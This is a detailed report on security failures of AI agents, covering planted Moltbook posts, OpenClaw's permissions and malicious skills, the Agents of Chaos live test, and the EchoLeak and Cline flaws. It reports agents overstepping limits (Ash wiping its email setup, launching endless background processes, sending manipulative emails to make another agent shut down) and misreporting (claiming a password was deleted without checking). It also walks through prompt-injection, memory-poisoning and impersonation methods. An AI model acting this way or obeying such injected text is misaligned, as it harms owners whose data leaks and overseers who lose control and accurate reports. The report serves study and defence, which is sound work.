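These runs pointed the agent at a single planted post. In a more realistic version, the agent browsed a feed in which one post in twenty was false. The same request to save then led to a misleading answer in 18% of runs (about eight of 45), or 11% with web search. These lower figures better represent an agent that reads a busy forum, although real owners may seldom ask for a full review of everything the agent has read. The tests used one small model, which also judged the answers, and a version of OpenClaw from January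 2026. Even so, they show that a filter for hostile instructions would not be enough, since these posts contained none.

### Secrets in ordinary conversation

An agent can also harm its owner by revealing private information in its posts. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a site like Moltbook with 2,533 agents. They gave each agent an invented owner with about 97 private details on subjects such as health, money and work, and let the agents post in 124 communities for 25 simulated days. Although nobody tried to extract private information, roughly 2% of the 111,209 posts and replies revealed some.

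More than 16% of posts in the community for introductions leaked private details, compared with fewer than 2% in communities about memory and agent tools. The previous reply in a thread also seemed to affect the next one. After a reply that gave away a secret, the next reply did so 12.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% after a reply that didn't.

Priyanshu and colleagues call this contagion, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the previous reply from that of the topic. Two neighbouring replies in an introductions thread both answer a post that invites agents to talk about their owners, so both are more likely to leak even if neither agent pays attention to the other. Separating the two effects would require comparing leaking and clean replies within the same thread, or planting both kinds of reply at random.

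In a second experiment, the researchers placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the site. Most versions included planted posts in which other agents chatted about their owners. With GPT-5, telling the agent to keep private information to itself cut the number of leaking posts from 2,296 to 482. With GPT-4o, the same instruction cut the number only from 2,624 to 2,102. How well such an instruction protects an owner therefore depends mostly on the model. The totals may overstate the harm, since another language model decided what counted as a leak, the most common kind in the main simulation was general identity, followed by employment, and the researchers regard their rates as an upper bound.

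Agents on the real site have published more sensitive information than an employer's name. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) removed personal data from 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments before releasing them as *The Moltbook Files*. Their software matched 48 API keys, 140 passwords and seven seed phrases, the word lists that restore a cryptocurrency wallet. Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted 572 strings that looked like API keys in a smaller collection, so the total clearly depends on the search pattern. Pattern matching also cannot distinguish a working key from a made-up example. Such leaks are a small share of what agents write, but search engines index the site, and anyone who finds a working key can use it.

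### An open database and an uncertain population

The largest known leak came from Moltbook itself. Schlicht has said that he had an AI write all of the site's code. On 31 January the security company Wiz found that the site's database lacked the rules that should have restricted access. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone on the internet could read 1.5 million login tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained OpenAI keys. Anyone with a token could post as the agent it belonged to. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found the same fault independently.

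Outsiders could also write to the database. After the site had blocked access to the most sensitive records, researchers at Wiz could still edit existing posts, and they changed one to prove it. Moltbook closed this gap early on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz's first message. Until then, an attacker could have reached a large audience without votes or followers by inserting instructions into a popular post by an agent that others already trusted. Wiz does not identify anyone who did this, but says the fault casts doubt on the posts, votes and scores from that period. 10a Labs, Zhang, Mei and colleagues, and Zerhoudi and colleagues all analysed collections that include those days.

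The database also raised doubts about who was posting. It listed only 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, or about 88 each, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. A person could post through the same interface with a short script. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots."

Other evidence on whether people were directing the agents is mixed. Activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which Zhang, Mei and colleagues take as a sign that people were prompting most agents directly. But the median post received its first comment within 16 seconds, faster than most people could read it and type an answer. The same researchers found shared names, matching schedules or duplicated text among 3,734 agents, nearly 14% of the total, which suggests that many had a common owner.

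Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether an agent wrote an individual post unprompted or on its owner's instructions, because an owner can privately tell an agent to write exactly what it might have written anyway. They allow one partial exception, for a post that responds to a news event too quickly for a person to have ordered it.

As 10a Labs points out, a hostile post is no less dangerous to the agents that read it when a person wrote it. The mix of accounts matters more for how many agents could be victims. A script that only publishes posts does not read the feed, so nothing in the feed can hijack it. If many of the 1.5 million accounts were scripts like this, far fewer than 1.5 million agents were at risk, and some of the compliant replies that researchers counted may not have come from agents. By June 2026 Moltbook claimed 2.9 million registered agents and listed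 about 207,000 of them as verified by a human owner. Verification links an agent to a person, but it does not show how much of the feed the agent reads or what it could do if a post misled it.

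## OpenClaw: a personal agent with broad permissions and add-on skills

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, so the harm a hostile post can do there depends largely on what OpenClaw lets an agent do on its owner's computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the software in November 2025 and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw in January 2026. He has since joined OpenAI, and a foundation now runs the project. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026.

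### How a chat message becomes a command

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs continuously on the owner's computer or on a rented server. The owner talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal. The Gateway passes each message to a language model and carries out the tool calls the model returns. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though an owner can use a local one. The agent's tools let it run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), change files, fetch web pages, send messages and schedule tasks.

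The owner's machine also stores the credentials, memory files and skills that the agent keeps between conversations. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned that OpenClaw kept login tokens and API keys in unencrypted files. *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, from Auth0, which sells login software, describes a single plain-text file of keys that every skill could read. Memory files hold notes that the agent writes for itself. Each skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, holds the instructions in ordinary language.

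*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that every part of OpenClaw runs with the full privileges of the person who started it. Someone who controls the agent can therefore do most of what the owner could do, such as opening private files, using saved keys and writing to friends in the owner's name.

### Messages, web pages and skills

OpenClaw's controls are strictest for people who message the agent directly. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and the agent does not process the sender's messages until the owner approves the sender. The agent responds only in approved group chats, and usually only when someone mentions it by name.

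Anyone who gets past these checks can use all of the agent's tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that the project supports use by a single owner or a team whose members trust one another, and that people who might attack each other need separate installations.

Pairing codes don't protect against hostile text that the agent fetches itself. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can carry hostile instructions even if only the owner can message the agent. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives the example of an owner who asks the agent to research a topic and post about it on social media. Hidden text in a search result could make the agent read secrets from the machine and publish them in the post.

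*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the first part of this route. An agent read a web page containing an attacker's instruction and printed the attacker's text instead of completing the owner's task. This single demonstration, with a harmless result, shows that the route exists but not how often it works.

OpenClaw puts markers around outside content to label it as untrusted, and removes text that imitates the special codes some self-hosted models use to tell one speaker from another. This prevents one form of forgery, but the experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a model may still respond to a passage's style rather than its label. OpenClaw opens a separate session for each incoming Gmail message, which keeps conversations apart but leaves the agent's tools in place. The maintainers advise owners to have a second agent without tools read untrusted mail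 and pass on a summary. The summary could still repeat a lie from the email, but an attacker who hijacked the second agent would gain very little.

Skills are different because the owner chooses to install them. Many come from ClawHub, the project's own marketplace, and users usually don't know who wrote them.

### Input that outlasts the session

A hostile web page normally drops out of the model's context when a session ends, but memory files can preserve its effect. Deng and colleagues planted an invented rule in an agent's memory, and the agent refused a harmless request in later sessions because of it. The attacker must first get the text saved, and the tests on the replica of Moltbook showed that this is not guaranteed. Once the text is saved, the attacker doesn't have to do anything more.

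OpenClaw's security policy treats memory files as trusted and rules out vulnerability reports that depend on an attacker being able to edit them. This is reasonable when the attacker would already need access to the disk. But the agent also edits these files, and what it writes may come from an untrusted web page.

A hijacked agent could also have made lasting changes to its own settings, because OpenClaw's list of forbidden changes was incomplete, according to an advisory in OSV, a public database of software flaws. In version 2026.4.23, the maintainers replaced that list with a short list of permitted changes. They rated the flaw as high severity even though only the owner could use the entry point, because they do not trust the model itself.

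Installed skills last longest. OpenClaw lists them in the model's standing instructions under a heading that calls them mandatory, and tells the model to check the list before replying and follow any skill that fits the task. A malicious skill can therefore stay inactive for weeks until the owner asks for something that matches its description. Deng and colleagues also built a skill that replaced a legitimate one, so that an ordinary request produced output the attacker had chosen.

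### Counts of malicious skills and exposed machines

Koi Security identified 341 malicious skills on ClawHub in a report of 4 February 2026, according to ClawDocs' *Security Overview*, an unofficial guide. Auth0 puts the later total at more than 800, or about 20% of the marketplace. Auth0 also says the campaign mainly sought the file of stored keys. Academic papers cite lower numbers. Zhang, Li and colleagues refer to more than 300 malicious skills, and *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a peer-reviewed study that found 157.

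The totals for malicious skills differ partly because researchers looked at different times and required different degrees of proof. Other counts cover skills with security flaws, which can be accidental, as when a careless author leaves a key unprotected. ClawDocs lists a finding by the security company Snyk that 36% of skills had security flaws, and Deng and colleagues cite an audit that put the share at about 26%. None of these figures measures how many people installed a malicious skill.

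Three days after Koi's report, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and added a code scanner. But Wang and colleagues found that the scanner OpenClaw runs at installation ignored SKILL.md, so it would miss an attack written there in plain English.

Estimates of exposed installations, meaning those that outsiders can reach over the internet, vary even more. ClawDocs reports that SecurityScorecard, a security-ratings company, found 40,214 on 2 February by searching for OpenClaw's browser icon. A week later, follow-up scans found more than 135,000, while the search engine Shodan showed 42,665. An exposed installation may still require a password, and a count of icons can include test machines and decoys, so these are not counts of hijacked agents. The danger also differs from that of untrusted inputs, because an attacker who can log in to the Gateway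 does not need to trick the model.

These counts date from February. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the new setup program will not complete a network installation that lacks authentication.

### A test of 1,566 paths from skills to sensitive operations

Wang and colleagues tested whether text in a skill could reach sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file, in eleven open-source agents. OpenClaw was the most popular of these. They first searched each agent's code for routes from a skill to such an operation and found 1,566. For each route, a language model wrote a plausible skill containing a unique marker. The researchers installed the skill, ran the agent in a fresh session and checked whether the marker reached the operation. If it did not, the model could revise the skill and try again within a fixed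 limit. They counted a vulnerability only when the marker arrived by the expected route and they also observed a harmful effect, such as the agent disclosing a planted file.

They verified 104 vulnerabilities, or 6.6% of the routes. Of these, 49 let the skill's author run commands, 27 disclosed files, 22 changed files, five sent network requests and one ran code. OpenClaw had 24, the most of any agent, followed by OpenCode with 17 and Hermes Agent with 16. Writing and revising the skills cost $2.19 in model fees, not counting the fees for running the agents.

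Whether some of the 104 count as vulnerabilities depends on what an owner agrees to by installing a skill. Many useful skills run commands, and an owner who installs one has asked the agent to follow it. Wang and colleagues would accept such a command if the program had checked it, the user had consented to that kind of use, or the program still had a record that the text came from a skill when it acted. They argue that the agents' designers recognise this boundary too, since eight of the eleven programs have settings that require approval for sensitive actions.

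Their argument is strongest where the owner has turned those settings on. The eight agents had 89 of the vulnerabilities, and the researchers repeated each attack under the strictest approval settings that worked without a person present. Of the 89 attacks, 31 still succeeded. OpenClaw accounted for 22 of those, out of 24 attacks against it. Against the other seven agents, nine of 65 attacks succeeded, and none succeeded against three of them.

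In 19 of OpenClaw's 22 cases, the approval setting covered commands but not the separate tools that read and write files. In the other three, the program had a rule that should have applied, but the default route for local commands never checked it. In those three cases, an owner who had asked to approve every command could reasonably have expected protection. The first 19 are harder to classify because the setting worked as designed, but an attacker could still read private files.

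The researchers also pasted the text of each skill into an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked this way, including just one of OpenClaw's 24. Some attacks might have failed on any second attempt because agents behave differently from run to run, but that cannot explain OpenClaw's result, since 22 of the same 24 worked again as installed skills in the approval test. The more likely reason is OpenClaw's standing instruction to read and follow any skill that fits, which gives a stranger's text more influence in a skill than it would have in a message from the owner.

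To see whether real skills use the same routes, the researchers ran 633 of them in 2,963 combinations of skill and agent. About a quarter of the runs used a vulnerable route. These skills were not necessarily malicious, but an attacker using the same routes could hide in normal activity. The researchers then turned copies of 15 skills into attacks by making small changes, often just replacing one web address. All 15 attacks succeeded. Seven were on OpenClaw, and one of those sent a full set of login details to the attacker's server. The researchers selected the 15 skills by hand, so these results do not show how often such attacks would succeed in general.

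All the agents used the same model, deepseek-v4-flash, and a different model might have followed fewer of the hostile skills. The tests used OpenClaw 2026.5.6, which predates 2.0, so the maintainers may have closed some of the gaps since. The tests ran without a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and programs a tool can reach, except for one agent's built-in isolation of code. None of the eleven agents turns on a sandbox by default.

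### Flaws in the program itself

Zhang, Li and colleagues looked for ordinary programming errors in the code that connects the model to the machine. These errors matter even if the model refuses every hostile instruction. In one past flaw, OpenClaw copied the name of a working folder into the model's standing instructions, so an attacker's text in that name would look like the operator's. In another, it wrote a Telegram address into an error message, which could leak information even if no one hijacked the agent.

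The researchers collected all 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. They could recover the vulnerable code for 446. Of these, 12 were rated critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The most common type of flaw, with 77 cases, let someone get around a permission check.

So many advisories in fifteen weeks is a poor record, but the number is high partly because the program is popular and many people were looking for flaws. The total also leaves out most of the attacks that matter to owners whose agents read strangers' text, because the maintainers count prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it also gets past a permission rule, a login check or the sandbox.

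The researchers then tested whether automatic code scanners could find such flaws. They wrote new rules based on the 229 advisories published before April and tried them on the 217 that came later. Two widely used scanners detected far more of the later flaws with the new rules than with their standard ones: Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was generous, since a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the repair later changed.

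The same rules raised many false alarms on the live code of June 2026. They produced 7,229 findings, and only six of the 50 that the researchers checked by hand matched a dangerous pattern. The true share is probably below 12%, because the sample overrepresented rules that seldom fire, and all six matches came from those rules. The scanners can help a reviewer who has time to check the results, but the number of findings is not an estimate of how many flaws remain.

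### Why owners grant the access

In its announcement of version 2.0, OpenClaw describes an agent that watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends the important ones to Telegram. In a second example, the owner's brother messages to ask which iPad the owner bought for their father. The owner tells the agent to find the answer and reply, and the agent searches the owner's email for the receipt.

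The second task needs all three of Willison's conditions for data theft: the agent reads a message from someone else, searches private mail and sends information out. Composio's *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream* criticises the program but also summarises a user's case for it. Brandon Wang uses OpenClaw for inbox reminders, appointments and other tasks, and finds it more useful as it builds up written routines for them. An owner with months of such routines has a reason to keep the agent's access in place.

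In February, the security expert Shea-Blymyer said that average users might want to stay away from OpenClaw, but that researchers could learn a lot from hobbyists before companies tried such agents (Goldman, 2026). In March, China restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks.

### Warnings, fixes and current defaults

The maintainers warned users early. In the first week of January, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) called running an agent with shell access "spicy", and days later OpenClaw (2026) added that "prompt injection is not solved". The project later put O'Reilly, who had found the fault in Moltbook's database, in charge of security. By June, according to a post by Steinberger on how OpenClaw had become safer, volunteers were sorting vulnerability reports and automatic scanners were checking new code before it was added.

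The maintainers say that an owner should first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and should assume that the model can be manipulated. The default settings restrict who can talk to the agent but are permissive about where it can act.

| Setting | Default in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access to the Gateway | Only from the same machine, except in container images (ready-made packages for servers), which accept outside connections |
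| Messages from unknown people | Most channels reply with a pairing code |
| Commands on the owner's machine | Run without asking for approval |
| Sandbox | Off |
| Conversations of other agents on the same Gateway | Any agent outside a sandbox can read them |
| Sending messages | The agent can write to other conversations and other chat apps |

The main weakness in this arrangement is that hostile text in a web page or skill never passes through the pairing check. If the text causes the model to run a command, no approval prompt or sandbox blocks it by default. Wang and colleagues had to turn off approvals in several other agents to get the permissive conditions they wanted for their test, but they did not need to change OpenClaw.

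The maintainers describe the lack of approval prompts as a deliberate choice for a single trusted owner, not a vulnerability in itself. They argue that constant requests for approval get in the way of a busy agent. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduces an optional compromise in which commands on an approved list run immediately and a second model reviews the rest. The reviewer can allow a low-risk command once, but must pass anything doubtful to a person. When they announced this option, the maintainers said they might later make it the default for more users if it proved useful. Like the agent, the reviewer is a language model reading text that an attacker may have influenced, although its job is narrower.

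The security programme page on OpenClaw's website may mislead owners, because it still describes a default that blocks unapproved commands, while the newer documentation describes one that allows them. Owners who want that protection have to turn it on, and the results from the May version suggest that they should also restrict the file tools.

The sandbox does more to limit the damage, because it can confine file tools as well as commands. It also stops a confined agent from reading most other agents' conversations. OpenClaw called the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" in its June documentation. A sandboxed agent may still be able to read the owner's email and send messages, which is enough for an attacker to steal that email.

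## Agents of Chaos: a live test with real mailboxes and strangers

In February 2026, a research group based mainly at Northeastern University gave six OpenClaw agents working email accounts and invited colleagues to try to break them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes sixteen cases from the trial. Unlike researchers who count hostile pages and posts, the group could see both what someone said to an agent and what the agent then did.

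### Six agents and twenty testers

Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server, with 20 gigabytes of storage. It had a ProtonMail account and access to the chat service Discord. It could run any shell command and edit any file in its workspace, including its memory and standing instructions. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

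Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. They could make ordinary requests or attack the agents in any way they liked. Their attacks included impersonation, emotional pressure, hidden instructions and attempts to use up the agents' resources. Every agent had an owner, the operator who set it up and controlled its machine. Shapira and colleagues call everyone else a non-owner. The agents acted mostly when somebody messaged them, partly because their scheduled tasks often failed until a software update midway through the trial.

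### Four failures

A researcher told Ash, an agent he did not own, that one of his emails had gone missing. He rejected the fixes Ash offered, accused it of breaching privacy and said that time was running out. Then he asked for a table of all the emails since the previous day. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines and, when he asked for more, the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Nothing in the system checked whether he was entitled to read the mailbox, so the model's judgement was the only barrier. The agents Doug and Mira also ran commands and handled files for non-owners when the request did not look harmful.

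The team used an agent called Jarvis to test whether an agent would protect private details that nobody had marked as secret. They invented an owner and planted his bank account number, Social Security number and medical details in routine emails. According to the case summary, Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. But when a non-owner claimed to be working on a project with the owner and asked for the full text of recent emails, Jarvis supplied it with the numbers intact. The refusal depended on how the person phrased the request, whereas a check on the outgoing text would have found the number under either phrasing.

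A researcher emailed Ash a made-up password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, and as she kept pressing, it raised the option of resetting the whole account. It asked her to confirm, checked once more, and then wiped its own email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the password was gone but never checked, and the message was still in the mailbox on ProtonMail's site. Developers often rely on confirmation to prevent this sort of damage, but the agent asked the person who wanted the deletion rather than the owner, who would lose the use of the account.

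In the fourth failure, Ash accepted a false identity. It had already rejected one researcher's requests as suspicious, so the researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In the same channel, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused the requests. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the impostor as its owner. On the impostor's orders, it overwrote the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that every new conversation includes it. That would help on Discord, but an agent that also works through other services may have no equally stable ID to check there.

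### What the agents refused

Ash resisted some attacks completely. One tester asked it to publish a fake system notice on a simulated version of Moltbook. The notice contained encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside email address and spread a false warning of a data wipe. Ash decoded the instructions, identified their purpose and refused to post the notice. The tester then uploaded a picture of a corkboard with similar instructions pinned to it. Ash read them but did not follow them. It also dismissed made-up settings and tags used to claim administrator rights, and it resisted more than 14 variations.

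However, these attacks were easy to recognise because they used encoded text, false authority and demands to ignore earlier commands, and the tester claimed to be testing the agent's security. The logs come from a channel named "red-teaming", the usual term for such tests, which may have been another clue. An agent that found the same picture among a stranger's attachments would have had less warning.

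A slower attack on the same agent worked. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. This was indirect prompt injection through a text that Ash treated as its own rules. In a later version of the study, which links to the raw logs, Shapira and colleagues report that Ash refused to act on the holidays about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the entry, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, until Ash complied. Ash sent Flux manipulative emails meant to make Flux shut down, and removed people from the server when the researcher added a list of banned members. It also gave the link to another agent without being asked. The system kept no record that a non-owner could change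 these rules at any time.

In other cases, the agents kept refusing. Ash would not forge the sender's address on an email, despite flattery and assurances that the exercise was harmless. A day after handing over the private emails, Jarvis refused to change a bank account number in the stored messages, even though the tester pointed out that it could access the files.

The agents did much better when the requested act looked wrong whoever asked for it, such as forging an address or altering someone's records, than when the only problem was who was asking. Listing recent emails or resetting an account, for example, is routine when the owner asks but a violation when a stranger does.

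Doug and Mira passed one test for a poor reason. A researcher emailed them from his own address, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the story, then sought confirmation from the Discord account that the email described as stolen. An impostor in control of that account would have given the same reassurance. The agents also rejected every other proof of identity the tester offered, so a real owner who had lost his accounts could not have convinced them.

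### Who is speaking, and what may they ask?

Shapira and colleagues trace many of the failures to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a consistent account of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

Such pressure doesn't have to look like an attack. Ash had published the names of six lab members without asking them, and one of them complained. His complaint was justified, but he rejected each remedy and demanded a larger one. Ash deleted names from its memory and eventually agreed to leave the server, then reversed that decision after a single message from its owner. A filter for injected instructions would have missed this pressure because it came as ordinary requests from an upset person.

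Even if an agent knows who is speaking, it still has to work out what that person may ask for, because authority depends on the particular request. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) considers an assistant that a team shares in a company chat. Under one policy in the study, only the person who made a request, or someone they have named, can cancel it. The requester's manager has no automatic right to do so.

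Some developers take part of this decision away from the model. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with several people, describes systems that link each user's identity to a structured record of permissions. Such a system could have blocked the request for 124 emails, however urgent it sounded. It is less useful when the agent's job is to talk to outsiders, because the agent must then decide sentence by sentence what to tell them.

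*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in that role. In one example, the agent sells a used car for an owner who has told it the lowest acceptable price, and the buyer pushes to learn that price. Nine models did fairly well, leaking private facts in about 12% of conversations and refusing legitimate requests in about 14%. Three others leaked in only 3% but refused legitimate requests in 67%, so they kept secrets mostly by being unhelpful. Prompts and extra training shifted models between the two kinds of error, and no method tested brought both close to zero. Li works for Pine AI, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells an agent that makes phone calls for its customers. Still, the result suggests that telling an agent to distrust everyone except its owner would be a poor remedy for the failures in the live test.

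### What the live test can establish

People improvising against a running system found problems that a test author might not have anticipated. Flux misread its own Discord messages as coming from a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. When asked to keep an eye on a file, Ash started two background programs that would never stop. Ten emails with attachments of about ten megabytes each overwhelmed an email server.

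The cases include no failure rates, which Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Shapira (2026), on the *Agents of Chaos* website, lists ten vulnerabilities and six "safety behaviors", but these totals are not a score. One of the safety behaviors is an agent teaching another to download research papers, which involved no attack. One of the vulnerabilities is Moonshot's service cutting off answers on politically sensitive subjects.

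The cases also don't show how the models rank. The two Claude agents appear in only two of the ten vulnerabilities, but the researchers tested Ash more than any other agent. When a researcher asked Doug and Mira, which had the same model and owner, to each move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira about the pattern, and Mira asked their owner for guidance. With one attempt per agent, nobody can tell whether the different responses came from the agents' earlier conversations or from chance.

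The setup made some failures more likely. The team acknowledges in the later version of the study that it let untrusted people message the agents directly, against OpenClaw's advice. Three of the four failures described above happened on Discord, where an owner can keep strangers out. The email reset is harder to dismiss, because anyone can write to a mailbox. According to the website, the agents were also instructed to help any researcher who asked, which makes it harder to distinguish obeying a stranger from obeying the owner. That instruction does not explain everything, since the agents also carried out requests from people outside the lab whom their owners had never mentioned, and a general instruction to be helpful hardly covers giving away other people's emails.

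The later version of the study corrects three claims in the first, and each correction makes the agents' behaviour look less extreme. The first version reported that a non-owner had set two agents talking to each other for at least nine days. According to the later version, they talked for about an hour and then stopped by themselves. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey published in May, repeats the nine-day figure. The first version also described Ash as readily obeying the planted holidays, without mentioning the refusals. Finally, it described the email reset as the loss of a mail server, although Ash had wiped only its local installation. Northeastern University's news article makes a similar error when it mentions agents "erasing entire email servers". Readers can check the corrections against the team's published logs, which few reports of agent failures include.

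### Later tests and measured rates

Newer models have since overtaken both of those used in the study, and nobody appears to have rerun it on them. The closest later live test is Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents*, published in April 2026. It took place on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, running several OpenAI models, posted, traded and sent messages on behalf of people. The testers sent one agent a message, presented as a game, that asked for its user's private wallet data and told it to pass the message on. All six agents in the test group disclosed the data and forwarded the message, which circulated for over twelve minutes. Ash had refused to spread a comparable message. The different models may explain this, but so may the presentation, because a game is less obviously hostile than the encoded system notice sent to Ash.

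Microsoft's testers also exploited the weakness that Doug and Mira had shown when they tried to verify their owner. Three fake accounts contacted an agent about an invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it, so an agent that tried to check the story reached only the attacker. One victim replied with summaries of its private conversations with five others. A small fraction of agents adopted habits that limited how far attacks spread. Like the earlier study, this one reports selected cases and gives no overall rates.

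Researchers can measure how often a failure occurs by turning a case into a controlled experiment. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the suspected cause. Agents on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. These figures are not the chance of failure in ordinary use, because every scenario came from an incident in which an agent had already gone wrong. The study excluded research prototypes, so its results do not directly test the findings about Ash and the others. The same design would suit those cases, since a tester could have the owner and a stranger make an identical request many times and compare the results.

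*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) measured similar failures in a simulated world of businesses, inboxes and people. The tests included traps in which an agent could, for example, email someone the user had not approved or repeat a private detail on a shared thread. OpenClaw committed a violation in 26% of trap runs. Three recent models with only basic instructions did so in 25% (Claude Opus 5.5), 28% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 41% (GLM 5.3 Flash). The researchers reread the runs that the graders had flagged and found clear harm in 9%, 16% and 19% respectively. They considered the rest debatable or errors in the test.

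The researchers work for Wajo, whose own assistant, Fo, had the best result, with violations in 6% of runs. Their comparison of Fo with and without its guardrails is still informative. With the guardrails on, the model tried to send much the same unrequested emails as it did without them, but the program held each message and asked the user first. Ash, by contrast, had put its question to the stranger. The extra protection takes some of the user's attention. Fo's simulated user had to answer about 0.8 questions per trap task, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for the three models with basic instructions.

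## Disclosed flaws and real harm in workplace and coding agents

In the live test, researchers attacked agents they had set up for it. Since 2025, security researchers have also reported many ways to hijack agents that companies and software developers use on real email and code. Most of these reports show only that an attack could work, but at least one describes a real attack that installed unwanted software on people's computers.

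### EchoLeak: a stranger's email and a company's files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. In January 2025 the security startup Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee a single email. Ravia (2025) describes the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

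When an employee asks Copilot a question, the program searches their mailbox and documents and passes the relevant text to the model. If the search picked up the attacker's email, the model also received the attacker's instructions to find the most sensitive information it had been given and put it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared, which sent the information to the attacker.

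Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The employee still had to ask Copilot something that made the search retrieve the email. Aim's researchers found ways to make retrieval more likely but did not publish a success rate.

The attack got past several of Microsoft's defences. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions passed the email because the text read like a note to the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could be made to fetch material from elsewhere. Each defence targeted a particular form of attack, and none enforced the more important rule that a message from outside the company should not influence how information inside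 it is used. Ravia calls a breach of this rule an "LLM scope violation".

Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. It tried a fix in April and found related problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss thought five months was very long for such a flaw. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim published its findings on 11 June 2025.

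It is less clear whether customers could have protected themselves in the meantime. Ravia says that no setting or change in employees' behaviour would have stopped the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter page from the same team, mentions a setting that keeps Copilot from using external emails. The two accounts may refer to different dates, because Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced such options.

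Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of no affected customers either. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. Their paper also concludes that private disclosure prevented harm, which is a better description because only Aim's researchers are known to have taken data.

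### Cline: from a bug report to a tampered release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests on the project's page at GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit these, and the agent could run shell commands. In its *Post-mortem*, Cline acknowledges that this effectively gave every GitHub user command-line access.

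The agent's listed permissions allowed it to read the project's code but not change it. The list did not show that the agent shared a temporary file store with the automated job that published Cline's nightly releases. That job held the publishing passwords. An attacker who hijacked the agent could leave altered files in the store, wait for the nightly job to use them, and collect the passwords.

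The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Khan's *Clinejection* lists three further attempts to reach the company over the next five weeks, including a message to its chief executive. None produced a substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

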